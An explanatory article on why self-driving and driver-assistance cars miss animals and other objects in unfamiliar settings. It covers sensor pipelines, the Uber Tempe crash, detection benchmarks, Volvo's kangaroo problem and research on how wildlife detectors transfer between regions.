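# Sensor and detection failures of self-driving cars in unfamiliar environments: animals, weather and regional differences

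## How a self-driving car detects objects, and what its training covers

A self-driving car detects objects using software trained on recorded drives, which processes data from cameras and, in many designs, radar and lidar. The software locates and identifies each object, estimates how it is moving, and passes the result to the system that steers and brakes. Cars with driver assistance, which still need a human at the wheel, detect objects in the same way. In both, detection can fail when the car meets something that was not in the recordings, such as a kangaroo, or when weather degrades the sensor signal.

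### Who drives, and under what conditions

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard engineers and regulators usually use, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance, the system steers, controls speed or does both, while a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. From level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it operates and is called an automated driving system, though at level 3 a person must still take over on request. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer several levels. Automatic emergency braking also depends on detecting objects, but it has no level because it intervenes only for a moment.

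Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model Y manual, states, "You are driving Model Y at all times", and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), calls it a "partial automation system" in a letter to the company. Waymo's robotaxis, by contrast, carry passengers with nobody driving. A supervised car may complete a trip safely because the human braked for a deer, so a safe trip alone doesn't show that the system can detect such hazards.

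Except at level 5, a system also has an operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather, light and other conditions in which its designers intend it to work. In 2018, one of the automated cars Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the cars' domain was premapped urban and rural roads, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software enforced only part of this domain. It could not start away from a mapped route, but the human operator had to judge the weather.

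The fatal crash happened inside that domain, on a mapped route and a dry road. An operational design domain records the conditions the designers intended the car to drive in, but it does not list everything that may walk onto the road. A quiet road on a clear night can meet every condition and still have an animal on it that does not appear in the training recordings.

### From signal to brake

A self-driving car may use cameras, lidar and radar to detect an object such as a deer 60 metres ahead, at the edge of a country road at night. A camera records the light the deer reflects as pixels with brightness and colour. It doesn't measure distance, so software has to infer that from the animal's size and position in the image, or by comparing views. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. A pulse that returns after 0.4 microseconds has travelled 120 metres, so the surface that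 reflected it is 60 metres away. Many such pulses form a cloud of points that shows the animal's rough shape. Radar times reflected radio waves in the same way, and the shift in their frequency also gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes.

Software called an object detector then separates the deer from the road and the trees and draws a box around it. It gives the box a distance and a class from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" or "animal". Tracking software links the boxes from successive moments into one moving object with a speed and a heading. Prediction software uses the track and the class to project the paths the deer may take over the next few seconds. If one of those paths crosses the car's own, the car brakes.

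The Tempe investigation documents these steps in a real system. Uber's software could class an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and it used the class to help predict the object's movement. For example, it expected a vehicle in a lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", treated the object's position as fixed, and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software also discarded its tracking history. If the software had classed a deer at the roadside as "other", it would have treated the deer as stationary until it stood in front of the car.

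The car encountered a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a "vehicle" and estimated her speed. Lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the software classified her as "other", without a speed, because a first lidar detection has no earlier position to compare with. Over the next 2.6 seconds the class switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" and then became "bicycle". At 1.5 seconds before impact it was unknown again. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the history from which it could have computed that she was crossing. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it within Uber's braking limits. The operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, did not brake either, and the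 car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The car was travelling at 44 mph, or 20 metres a second, and was some 110 metres away when radar first detected her. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the car could brake, it needed about 40 metres to stop, plus another 20 for a one-second delay that Uber had built in against false alarms. The sensors therefore detected her in time, and the failure was in classification and prediction. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when the object was reclassified. Current systems may perform several of these steps in a single neural network, but NHTSA still describes the task as detecting, recognizing and classifying objects and events, and then responding to them.

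### Two sensor sets in use in 2026

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars, and microphones that pick up sirens. Waymo (2024) claims that the system has overlapping views all around the vehicle, up to 500 metres away. When it announced the start of driverless operation with this system, Waymo (2026) said it combines sensor types because lidar and radar fill in when rain, grime or ice limits the cameras' view. Both announcements come from the manufacturer, and neither gives detection rates.

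Tesla relies on cameras alone. It removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and it has never sold a car with lidar, according to a Digital Trends article on its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* reports that the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, has eight cameras. Elon Musk has objected to lidar because of its cost. Critics usually object that a car with one type of sensor has no other type to fall back on, a concern also reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*.

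For the deer, this difference matters most at night. A brown animal in front of dark trees gives a camera little contrast, while lidar supplies its own light and measures the distance to an object even if the software cannot identify it. A camera-only car has to work out both identity and distance from the same images, so poor images make both less reliable. But adding sensors does not fix failures in the later steps. Uber's test car had lidar, radar and cameras, and two of the three had registered the pedestrian more than five seconds before the car hit her.

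### Learning from labelled examples

Before training, people draw a box around each object in recorded drives and name the object. The detector then produces its own boxes for the same recordings. A training program compares these with the human ones, adjusts the detector's internal numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. The trained detector depends on how things looked in those recordings. Its class list is the fixed set of names used in the labels, so it may give an object of another kind the wrong name or draw no box around it.

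Animals are easily left off these lists, as two public research datasets show. *nuScenes* (2019) labels 23 classes of object in 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, but its detection test uses only ten, which cover vehicles, pedestrians, two-wheelers, traffic cones and barriers. *DrivIng* (2026) labels animals as one of 12 categories. For its detection test, it merges categories to match those of nuScenes and leaves out animals because there were too few of them, which reduces the list to eight classes. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since a score computed from a handful of animals would mean little, but the published scores therefore do not measure how well a system detects animals.

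Companies train on private data collections, whose lists of object classes may well be longer. A car's screen does not reliably show what is on those lists. Tesla notes that its display may omit surrounding objects that the driving software takes into account, so a missing icon does not prove that the car failed to detect something.

### How average precision works

Researchers grade detectors mainly by average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that they compute for each class separately. It combines recall, the share of the real objects that the detector found, with precision, the share of its boxes that are right. Suppose that a test contains five deer and that a detector returns six boxes labelled "deer", each with a confidence value. Sorted by confidence, the boxes give this running count:

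| Box | Confidence | Is it a deer? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | yes | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| 2 | 90% | yes | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| 3 | 70% | no, a bush | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| 4 | 60% | yes | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| 5 | 40% | no, a post | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 6 | 30% | yes | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The score averages the precision at each newly found deer and a zero for the deer the detector never found: (100 + 100 + 75 + 67 + 0) / 5, or 68%. This is the area under a curve of precision against recall. According to *InfoFocus* (2020), the nuScenes version leaves out the part of the curve below 10% and rescales the rest.

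The result also depends on what counts as a correct box. In nuScenes, the centre of the box must lie within a set distance of the real object's centre, measured along the ground. The test scores the detector at distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages the four scores. Matching by centres tests whether the detector found an object separately from whether it got the exact size right. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) points out that sparse lidar data is often not enough to determine that size. If the centre of box 4 in the example lies 1.5 metres from the centre of its deer, the box is correct at 2 and 4 metres but wrong at 0.5 and 1. The score at the two stricter distances falls to 50%, and the average over all four is 59%. Averaging over the object classes as well gives the mean average precision that most papers report.

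The nuScenes test scores vehicles only within 50 metres, pedestrians and two-wheelers within 40, and cones and barriers within 30. Uber's car needed about 40 metres just to brake from 44 mph, so a high score does not show whether a detector would find a pedestrian early enough on a faster road. Average precision also gives equal weight to a pedestrian in the lane and one behind a fence. An animal outside the class list does not affect the score unless the detector labels it as a listed class, such as a pedestrian, which counts as one false detection.

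### Three forms of domain shift

Domain shift is a difference between the data used to train a detector and the data it receives in use. In one form, the car encounters a kind of object that was absent or nearly absent from the training data. A kangaroo might be one example, and Volvo tested its animal detection on kangaroos in Australia. The sensors may work perfectly in such cases, but the software has no suitable class for the object. In another form, a familiar kind of object looks or moves differently than it did in the training data. Examples include a truck with an unusual body and traffic with different driving habits. The software may then detect and classify the object correctly but still misjudge its distance or path.

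Degraded sensor data are a separate problem, because they can affect the detection of familiar objects too. NHTSA uses the term "reduced visibility conditions" for airborne obscurants, such as fog or dust, and light sources that the vehicle cannot clear and that hinder correct classification. Ordinary rain and darkness can fall outside the definition, since wipers and headlights may deal with them. Training on more labelled examples can help a detector recognise a new animal or interpret faint or noisy signals, but it cannot help the detector find an animal that left no usable trace in the sensor data. The two problems can also occur together, as when an unfamiliar animal crosses the road in fog.

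Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns customers about rare objects, such as cargo that protrudes from vehicles, and about low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog. It also urges extra caution in countries where the system is new, because each has its own infrastructure, driving behaviour and traffic patterns. Manufacturers write such warnings with liability in mind, so the warnings do not indicate how often the failures happen.

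Detectors can do worse outside the area they were trained on, even within the United States. For *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers used Waymo's recordings to train detectors on scenes from San Francisco and test them on scenes from Phoenix and suburban Mountain View, and the other way round. They reported a "pronounced domain gap" in 3D detection. They also suspected that the suburban recordings contained too few pedestrians to learn from, in which case part of the pedestrian result would reflect the amount of data and not the place. Detectors have changed a great deal since 2019, and companies now train on far more driving, but the experiment raises on a small scale the question of whether reliable detection in one environment carries over to another, which also applies to animals, weather and foreign roads.

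## A field report: Volvo's animal detection and kangaroos

Volvo developed its animal detection for Swedish roads and then tried it in Australia, where it had trouble with kangaroos. In June 2017 David Pickett, technical manager at Volvo Australia, told the ABC, the country's public broadcaster, that a kangaroo in mid-hop looked further away to the system than it was. News media in several countries repeated the remark. Simple geometry can reproduce the error he described, but there is little published evidence for it.

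### Why Volvo started with moose

Sweden recorded just over 47,000 road accidents with wild animals in 2010, about 7,000 of them with moose, according to Volvo Cars' 2011 press release *Volvo Car Corporation develops technology to avoid collisions with wild animals*. Moose are especially dangerous because they often roll over the front of the car and into the windscreen. The fact sheet *Älg och trafik* (Neumann, Ericsson and Seiler, 2011, updated 2019) gives an average of 5,864 moose accidents a year from 2010 to 2018, or 16 a day. These accidents killed 39 people and severely injured 120 over the nine years. About 7% of moose accidents injure someone, compared with 0.3% of roe deer accidents. Cars hit roe deer about seven times as often as moose, but accidents with roe deer and other deer killed only three people in the same period.

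Sweden had 4,339 moose accidents in the first nine months of 2026, 24% more than a year earlier, according to Dagens PS's *Kraftig ökning av viltolyckor* (2026).

Volvo therefore limited the first stage of the project to animals large enough to injure the people in the car, such as moose, deer and reindeer. It adapted a system that already braked for pedestrians. The 2011 design combined radar with an infrared camera, since most of these collisions happen at dawn, at dusk or in the dark winter months. To record examples, a team spent an evening at a safari park, driving very slowly along a trail where fodder had attracted moose, red deer and fallow deer. Feeding animals presumably stand or walk more than they run, and Volvo did not say what other recordings it used.

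Volvo introduced the finished function, Large Animal Detection, in the S90 saloon as part of City Safety, its automatic emergency braking system. According to Volvo Cars' *Exterior Large Animal Detection Volvo S90 1*, a picture caption from December 2015, the function could detect large animals that stood on the road or moved slowly across it with their side towards the car. It warned the driver first, and braked if the driver did not react.

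Volvo Cars' *Detecting obstacles with City Safety*, from the Canadian S90 owner's manual, explains that the system needs a clear view of the animal's contours, directly from the side, and movements normal for that animal. It warns that detection is limited for large animals that are running, partly hidden, or seen from the front or behind. A moose galloping across the road was therefore already a difficult case. A hopping kangaroo is smaller, moves fast and has a different shape, so it falls well outside the conditions in which Volvo claimed good performance.

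### The tests at Tidbinbilla

In late 2015 Volvo sent safety engineers to Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, to film kangaroos by the roadside. The company announced that it would use the data to develop the first system to detect kangaroos and brake for them at highway speeds. Its senior safety engineer, Martin Magnusson, said that kangaroos were smaller and behaved more erratically than the moose, reindeer and cows Volvo had studied in Sweden. Volvo therefore knew before the tests began that the animals differed between the two countries, and made the trip to collect the examples it lacked.

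The test system had a radar in the grille and a camera behind the windscreen. Volvo said its computer reacted in 0.05 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a human driver. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 32 metres in the time saved. However, the 0.05 seconds start only once the system has detected the object, so this advantage disappears if it detects a kangaroo late or not at all.

Volvo justified the work with figures from the NRMA, an Australian motoring organisation, which reported over 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year and more than AU$75 million in insurance claims, or roughly AU$3,750 per strike. Just Auto puts the national total close to 16,000 and attributes about 1,000 strikes a year to Tidbinbilla itself. That is a lot for a nature reserve, so the figure may describe the Canberra area, which Volvo named as the hotspot.

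The reported share of animal collisions in Australia that involve kangaroos also varies. BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos* gives 80%, citing the NRMA, and University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020) gives 90%.

The Australian totals also cannot be compared directly with the Swedish ones. Swedish drivers must by law report a collision with a moose or a deer, even if the animal seems unhurt, according to Dagens PS's *Älgolyckorna dubbleras nu i september och oktober* (2026), while the Australian numbers come from a motoring organisation and rely on insurance claims. Both sets of figures indicate how often drivers encounter the hazard, but not how often Volvo's system fails to detect it.

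### How a hop could distort the distance

Pickett told the ABC that a kangaroo in the air "actually looks like it's further away", then looks closer once it lands. ITS International reports that the cars used the ground as a reference point to judge an object's distance. Gilboy writes in *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* that the software judged distance from where the animal appeared to stand. Moose stay fairly level as they move, so tests with moose would not have exposed the weakness.

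None of these reports describes Volvo's algorithm, so the following calculation is a reconstruction based on the standard geometry of a single camera over a flat road.

Suppose the camera is at height H above the road and faces straight ahead. A point on the road at distance Z appears below the horizon in the image by an amount proportional to H/Z, so nearer points appear lower. If the software treats an animal's lowest visible point as touching the road, it can use that point's position in the image to calculate the animal's distance.

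When the kangaroo jumps, its feet are at height d above the road. They now appear below the horizon by an amount proportional to (H − d)/Z, which is less than before. The software still assumes that they touch the road, so it calculates

distance reading = Z × H / (H − d).

If the camera is 1.3 metres above the road, the kangaroo's feet are 0.5 metres in the air and the true distance is 40 metres, the reading is 40 × 1.3 / 0.8, or 65 metres. The error grows quickly with the height of the hop. The reading is 43 metres when the feet are at 0.1 metres, and 104 metres when they are at 0.8. A higher camera reduces the error. On a truck, with the camera at 2.5 metres, the reading for the half-metre hop would be 50 metres. A walking moose keeps at least one hoof on the road, so the height is zero and the formula gives the true distance.

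The changes in the reading may cause more trouble than the error at any one moment. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 28 metres a second, and the kangaroo hops straight across the road. A hop half a metre high lasts about 0.64 seconds, with 0.32 seconds each for the rise and the fall.

| Moment | Height of the feet | True distance | Distance reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 0 m | 49 m | 49 m |
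| Top of the hop | 0.5 m | 40 m | 65 m |
| Landing | 0 m | 31 m | 31 m |

The true gap closes steadily at 100 km/h, but the measured distance grows by 16 metres during the first half of the hop, as if the gap were widening at about 180 km/h. During the second half, the measured distance shrinks by 34 metres, as if the gap were closing at about 380 km/h.

At the top of the hop, the car is 1.4 seconds from the kangaroo, but the reading of 65 metres corresponds to 2.3 seconds. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 48 metres to stop from 100 km/h. In this example, it would have to begin braking at take-off, just before the readings start to show the animal moving away. The sudden apparent approach on landing could then trigger the brakes, but too late to avoid a collision. The tracking software could also reject the implied speed as impossible for an animal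 and treat the landed kangaroo as a new object.

Averaging a few images would not remove the error. Volvo's system processed 15 images a second, according to Auto Deadline, which published the Australian version of the 2015 announcement. At that rate it would record nine or ten images during the hop, and the kangaroo's feet would be off the ground in nearly all of them.

The reconstruction matches both parts of Pickett's remark, but an estimate based on the animal's apparent size might match them too. A kangaroo leaning forward mid-hop is shorter than one standing upright, so a system that expected an upright animal would overestimate its distance. The reported use of the ground as a reference favours the reconstruction, but the articles that mention this detail probably all go back to the same ABC report, so their number adds little support.

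### A changing outline

Pickett also said that a kangaroo's outline changes depending on whether it is sitting by the road, standing there or moving. "All these shapes are actually different", he said (Matthews, 2017). Digital Trends reports that Volvo found it hard even to identify the animal as a kangaroo.

A kangaroo's changing shape matters for a system that depends on clear body contours. A moose seen from the side has a level back and four long legs whether it stands or walks. A kangaroo may look compact in the grass, then upright, and a second later long and low above the road. If the detector recognises only some of these shapes, the box around the animal will appear and disappear as it moves, and the software will have few successive positions for computing the animal's path.

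The two problems need different fixes. More labelled images of kangaroos in every posture should help the detector recognise them, and researchers outside Volvo have since trained kangaroo detectors this way. But even with a perfect box around a kangaroo in mid-air, the system will get the distance wrong if it assumes that the bottom of the box touches the road. To correct that, it needs another way to measure distance, such as a second camera, lidar or radar.

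### Why the radar did not settle the distance

Volvo's test system already had radar, and how high a kangaroo's feet are off the ground should barely affect a radar's distance reading. If the camera-based estimate was 65 metres and the radar reading was 40, the software could have used the radar reading. Neither Volvo's 2015 announcement nor the reports of Pickett's interview explain why the radar did not solve the problem.

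The radar may not have picked out the kangaroo reliably. An animal reflects radar more weakly than a car does, and one crossing the road at a right angle is hard to tell from a stationary object by its speed. A car travelling at 100 km/h closes in on a signpost and on a kangaroo hopping straight across at the same 100 km/h. Only the kangaroo's sideways movement sets it apart, and car radars of that period measured direction much less precisely than distance.

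Another possibility is that the radar detected the kangaroo but the software did not match the radar echo to the box the camera system drew around the animal. Volvo's earlier pedestrian system had a radar in the grille, a camera by the mirror and a central control unit, according to Vision Systems Design's *Pedestrians detected by vision and radar* (2012). In such a design, the software has to decide whether an echo and a box belong to the same object. If the radar put the kangaroo at 40 metres and the camera put it at 65, the software might register two objects, an unidentified echo and an animal. Designers often require both sensors to agree before the car brakes hard, because unnecessary braking on a highway is also dangerous. A camera error can then keep the car from braking hard even when the radar measurement is correct.

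Pickett may also have been describing only the camera's part of the system. If so, the radar could have corrected the distance estimate some or even most of the time, and the failure would be less serious than the headlines implied.

### How far the evidence goes

All the reports are based on a few sentences from one company manager about a system still in development. None gives a detection rate, the number of kangaroos the cars encountered, or the speeds and lighting conditions in which the system failed. There is no published detection rate for moose either, so we can't measure the effect of moving from Sweden to Australia by comparing how the same system performs on both animals under similar conditions. Still, Pickett had no obvious reason to invent a fault in his own company's product, and the error he described is physically plausible.

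It is also unclear which system Pickett meant. Just Auto refers to prototypes of a self-driving XC90, while the BBC names the Large Animal Detection in the production 2017 S90 and XC90. In its 2015 announcement, Volvo described the kangaroo work as an extension of City Safety and stressed that it would not take responsibility away from drivers. If Pickett meant that function, "self-driving cars" was the wrong description. An attentive driver could still have braked if the system missed a kangaroo, but a car without a driver might have had nobody to brake.

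Reports also differ on the cause. Allianz's *The future is autonomous* (2021) attributes the difficulty to the kangaroo's ability to change direction suddenly. That would be a failure of prediction, which could occur even if the car had correctly identified the animal and measured its distance. Magnusson's comments about erratic behaviour also suggest this explanation. Without test data, nobody outside Volvo can tell how much each problem contributed.

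### Whether Volvo solved it

Volvo said publicly in 2017 that the problem was solvable. Pickett said it would not delay the introduction of driverless cars in Australia, though according to Allianz, Volvo considered it essential to find a solution first. After 18 months of work at Tidbinbilla, Volvo still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos, according to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars*.

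Volvo does not appear to have announced a finished kangaroo detection function since then. Its Canadian manuals list moose and horses as examples of large animals, but they would not be expected to mention kangaroos even if Volvo's Australian cars could detect them. The company may have improved the software without giving the change a name.

Volvo's electric EX90, introduced in Australia in 2024, had a sensor that could avoid the flat-ground error. It was the company's first model with lidar, which measures distance without relying on where an animal's feet appear in an image. Smy reports in *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* that Volvo then dropped lidar for 2026 and ended its contract with the supplier, Luminar. Without lidar, the cars must again rely on cameras and radar to judge how far away a kangaroo is.

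## Experiments that train in one place and test in another

Volvo published no figures on how much worse its system was at detecting kangaroos than moose. Researchers can measure this kind of drop in performance on public data. They train a detector on recordings from place A, then test it on new recordings from A and on recordings from place B. They also train a detector of the same design in B and compare the two detectors' scores there.

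A detector trained in one place may score lower in another partly because the second place's data are harder. Testing a detector trained on the second place's data helps show how much of the drop this explains. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same lidar-based detector on several public collections of driving data. After training on KITTI, a collection from the area around Karlsruhe in Germany, the detector scored 82.5% for nearby, unobstructed cars on KITTI itself, but 13.3% on nuScenes, a collection from Boston and Singapore. Even after training on nuScenes, it scored only 38.1% there, probably because the nuScenes lidar has 32 beams and KITTI's has 64, which leaves fewer points on each car. About 44 points of the 69-point drop therefore reflect harder test data, and about 25 reflect training on KITTI instead of nuScenes.

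Even those 25 points reflect more than geography, because the collections also differ in their sensors, weather and labelling rules. KITTI contains only clear days, while nuScenes includes rain and night. Argoverse, a collection from Miami and Pittsburgh, labels Ford's F-Series pickups as cars, while nuScenes labels some of them as trucks. Waymo's collection labels every kind of vehicle as a car. A detector trained under one set of rules loses points when scored under another, even if it locates every vehicle perfectly. Experiments isolate the effect of location best when they keep the equipment and rules the same and change only the location, as the 2019 test with Waymo's recordings from San Francisco and Phoenix did.

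### How software learns the background

Much of the public evidence on animals comes from camera traps, which are cameras that biologists fix in place outdoors and that heat or motion triggers. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona used 57,868 images from 20 such traps in the American Southwest. They trained software on images that ten of the traps took on even days, then tested it on images from odd days at the same ten locations and on images from nine locations absent from the training data. Alternating the days kept the season the same for training and testing at the shared locations. When they split the images at a single date instead, changes in the vegetation and the animal population made the test harder.

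A classifier, which names the animal in an image without locating it, was wrong on 19% of images from familiar locations and 41% of images from new ones. Both tests covered the same species in the same region, in similar proportions, so the increase must come mainly from the change of surroundings.

A fixed camera trap photographs the same bushes thousands of times. If it mostly catches bobcats, the classifier can reduce its training error by linking those bushes with the label "bobcat", without learning much about the animal. The link works on new images from that trap but fails everywhere else. Beery and colleagues illustrate the problem with a commercial image recognition service, which labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

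Cropping the images to the animals removed most of the background and lowered the error to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. The error was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. Lighting, camera angle and the animal's distance also change with the location, and a tight crop still shows some of the ground. Adding more images from the same traps did not help much. Accuracy at the new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The researchers estimated that the classifier needed 10,000 examples of a species to reach the same error rate at new locations as it did with 500 at familiar ones.

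Accuracy at new locations fell less for detecting animals than for identifying their species. Two object detectors had a mean average precision of about 77% at familiar locations and about 71% at new ones. When the researchers judged each burst of images by its single most confident box, the scores were about 85% at both familiar and new locations. This is encouraging for driving, because a car must first detect that something is on the road. But when a detector was set to find 95% of the animals, only 1% of its boxes were correct, so a car that braked for every box would constantly brake for false detections.

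### Wild animals in man-made surroundings

In *Animal Detection in Man-made Environments* (2019), Singh, Pietrasik and colleagues wanted to detect large animals from an autonomous vehicle patrolling the perimeter of Edmonton International Airport and from buses on Alberta highways. They collected, mostly from videos, about 164,000 labelled images of eight species, including moose, deer, bears and bison, and compared eight detectors.

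The main experiment compared two training sets, each with about 1,000 video images per species. The first set came from 33 complete video sequences, and the researchers tested the detectors on the other 539. The second set was spread over all the sequences, so nearly every background in the test also appeared in training. The score was the value at which average recall and average precision are equal. It was 35–60% when the backgrounds were new and almost perfect when they were familiar.

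Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the backgrounds. However, their second training set included frames from the same videos as the test, showing the same individual animals in the same light, so part of the near-perfect score probably comes from near-duplicates. One of the detectors, YOLOv3, provides stronger evidence of background learning. Its score more than doubled when any detected animal counted as correct, regardless of species. It had found many of the animals but chose the species based on the scenery. For instance, it labeled a deer as a bear in a landscape that resembled the bear footage. The other detectors made this mistake less often but missed the animal more often.

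The researchers also tried to fill gaps in detection with tracking software, but it helped very little because the detectors seldom found an animal in one frame and then lost it in the following ones. This pattern is worse for a car than scattered misses, because tracking can bridge a few missing frames but cannot follow an animal that the detector never finds.

Almost no photographs exist of moose at airports, so researchers made synthetic ones by cutting animals out of existing images along their outlines and pasting them into 14 airport scenes and 12 highway scenes. Detectors trained on only 78 of these synthetic images per species did clearly better in such scenes than detectors trained on 1,000 real photographs or 20,000 real video images per species. Rough outlines drawn by software worked as well as careful ones drawn by hand. When the researchers instead blended a rectangle around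 the animal into the scene, the detectors did worse than those trained on real images.

The test images were also synthetic and showed the same airports and highways as the training images, with the animals in other poses. The experiment shows that a detector can adapt to a known place with little data, but not whether it would detect a real moose there. Adapting a detector this way suits an airport vehicle that patrols the same fence every day better than a bus on a long highway, which passes far more than 12 backgrounds.

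### A kangaroo detector trained in simulation

A year after Volvo's problem became public, Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi (2018), of Deakin University in Australia, took simulation further in *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks*. They recorded how kangaroos stand, walk and hop, and transferred the movements to 3D models. They placed the models in four simulated highway scenes with vehicles, trees and buildings. Virtual sensors about 1.5 metres above the road and 10 to 50 metres from the animals produced 17,000 depth images, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour. A detector that uses such images does not have to infer distance from the position of the animal's feet, an inference that may have misled Volvo's system.

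Their detector was Faster R-CNN, a region-based convolutional network. Layers of small filters turn the image into maps of features, such as edges and simple shapes. A second stage uses these maps to propose 300 regions that might contain an object. The last stage decides whether each region shows a kangaroo and adjusts the box around it. The researchers compared a version with 13 filter layers to one with five, and to an older method that uses a fixed formula to describe edge directions and passes the description to a simple classifier.

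The detectors were tested on 5,000 simulated images, from different scenes than the training images, and on just over 250 real depth images of kangaroos at night in urban traffic. None of the detectors had trained on real images. The table gives each detector's average precision.

| Detector | Simulated images, all views | Simulated, from the front | Simulated, from behind | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
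| Older method with edge directions | 54.5% | 59.8% | 76.6% | 20% |
| Network with five filter layers | 89.3% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 54.7% |
| Network with 13 filter layers | 92.1% | 81.6% | 72.2% | 86.2% |

The two networks' scores were less than three points apart in simulation but more than 31 points apart on real images. A developer who looked only at the overall simulated score would therefore have had little reason to prefer the deeper network. In the breakdown by view, the smaller network did badly on kangaroos seen from the front or behind, a possible sign of its weakness.

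The test on real data was small, and its sensor was a Microsoft Kinect, a games console accessory with a range of only a few metres. The result is therefore weak evidence that the detector would spot a kangaroo 50 metres ahead on a highway. Saleh and colleagues also had no detector trained on real kangaroos for comparison, so we can't tell how close 86.2% is to the best achievable result. The deeper network processed nine images a second, so a car at 100 km/h would travel about three metres between images.

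### Regional wildlife models in 2026

Moving to a new region usually changes both the species and the scenery. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, reported that accuracy sometimes collapsed because of both changes. They proposed using a general detector to find animals of any kind anywhere, and a local classifier, trained on a smaller set of labelled images, to identify them. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) presented the problem as a public competition, with a test region whose species only partly matched those in the training data. It concluded that the best methods of the time could not handle the change.

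Seven years later, Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, used the same split for British wildlife. He left the general detector, MegaDetector, unchanged. For the classifier, he started from DeepFaune, a French consortium's model for European animals, gave it a new list of 28 British classes and continued its training on 42,719 cropped local images, a process called fine-tuning. He tested the result on 20,212 images from MammalWeb, a British project in which volunteers run camera traps.

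The British version gave the exact species, or correctly reported an empty image, in 88.8% of cases. The newest original DeepFaune did so in 56.5%, and SpeciesNet, a classifier for the whole world, in 59.0%. Most of this apparent benefit of local training comes from vocabulary. The original DeepFaune calls every squirrel "squirrel" and has no separate label for a pheasant, so it could not give the exact species for either. When Fergus accepted such group names as correct, the original scored 91.4% and the British version still 88.8%. The difference was no longer statistically clear once he allowed for many images coming from the same contributors. Starting from a newer base model raised the British version to 90.6%.

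Fine-tuning needed little local data. With a tenth of the training images, about 150 per class on average, accuracy was 88.7%. It was 87.9% when he repeated the training with all the images. A run with the smaller set took 22 minutes on one graphics processor. The base model had evidently learned most of what it needed from other images, and the local examples mainly taught it the right names.

Rare animals remained a problem. No model correctly identified any of the three images of muntjac, a small deer, or the three of red squirrels. The British version also misidentified 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species on its list that did not appear in the test. It reported an animal in 30% of the empty images, compared with 11% for the original DeepFaune. In a car, such false detections could cause unnecessary braking. But it also reported an animal in 99.4% of the images that contained one, so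 here too detecting animals was easier than identifying them.

Fergus also found that 1,039 of his 21,640 candidate test images were already in his training archive, although the two collections had separate origins. He removed every sequence that contained one. Otherwise, the test of unfamiliar places would have included familiar ones. Researchers are still studying transfer between continents. *WildIng* (2026) tests a wildlife model on images from the African savanna and on the camera-trap images from the American Southwest.

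A camera trap stays in one place and photographs animals as they pass, often at close range, and a biologist can check the pictures weeks later. From a fast car, an animal may cover only a few pixels when the car should start to brake. A car also passes so many backgrounds that its software has less opportunity to memorise any one of them. But if all its recordings of moose come from forest roads, the software can still learn to rely on the forest to recognise a moose. A car must brake for a roe deer and a fallow deer alike, so the results on detecting animals are more relevant to driving than those on identifying species. The detection results are also more encouraging, except in the Alberta experiments.

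### Car size in Germany and the United States

Cars are common in every collection of driving data, which allows larger experiments. Wang and colleagues used five collections: KITTI, nuScenes, and three from American cities (Argoverse, Waymo's, and one that the ride-hailing company Lyft recorded in Palo Alto). They trained one detector on each collection and tested each detector on all five. A predicted box counted as correct only if the volume it shared with the real car's box was more than 70% of the volume that the two boxes covered together. On nearby, unobstructed cars in Waymo's collection, the detector trained on KITTI scored 11.9%, while the one trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3%.

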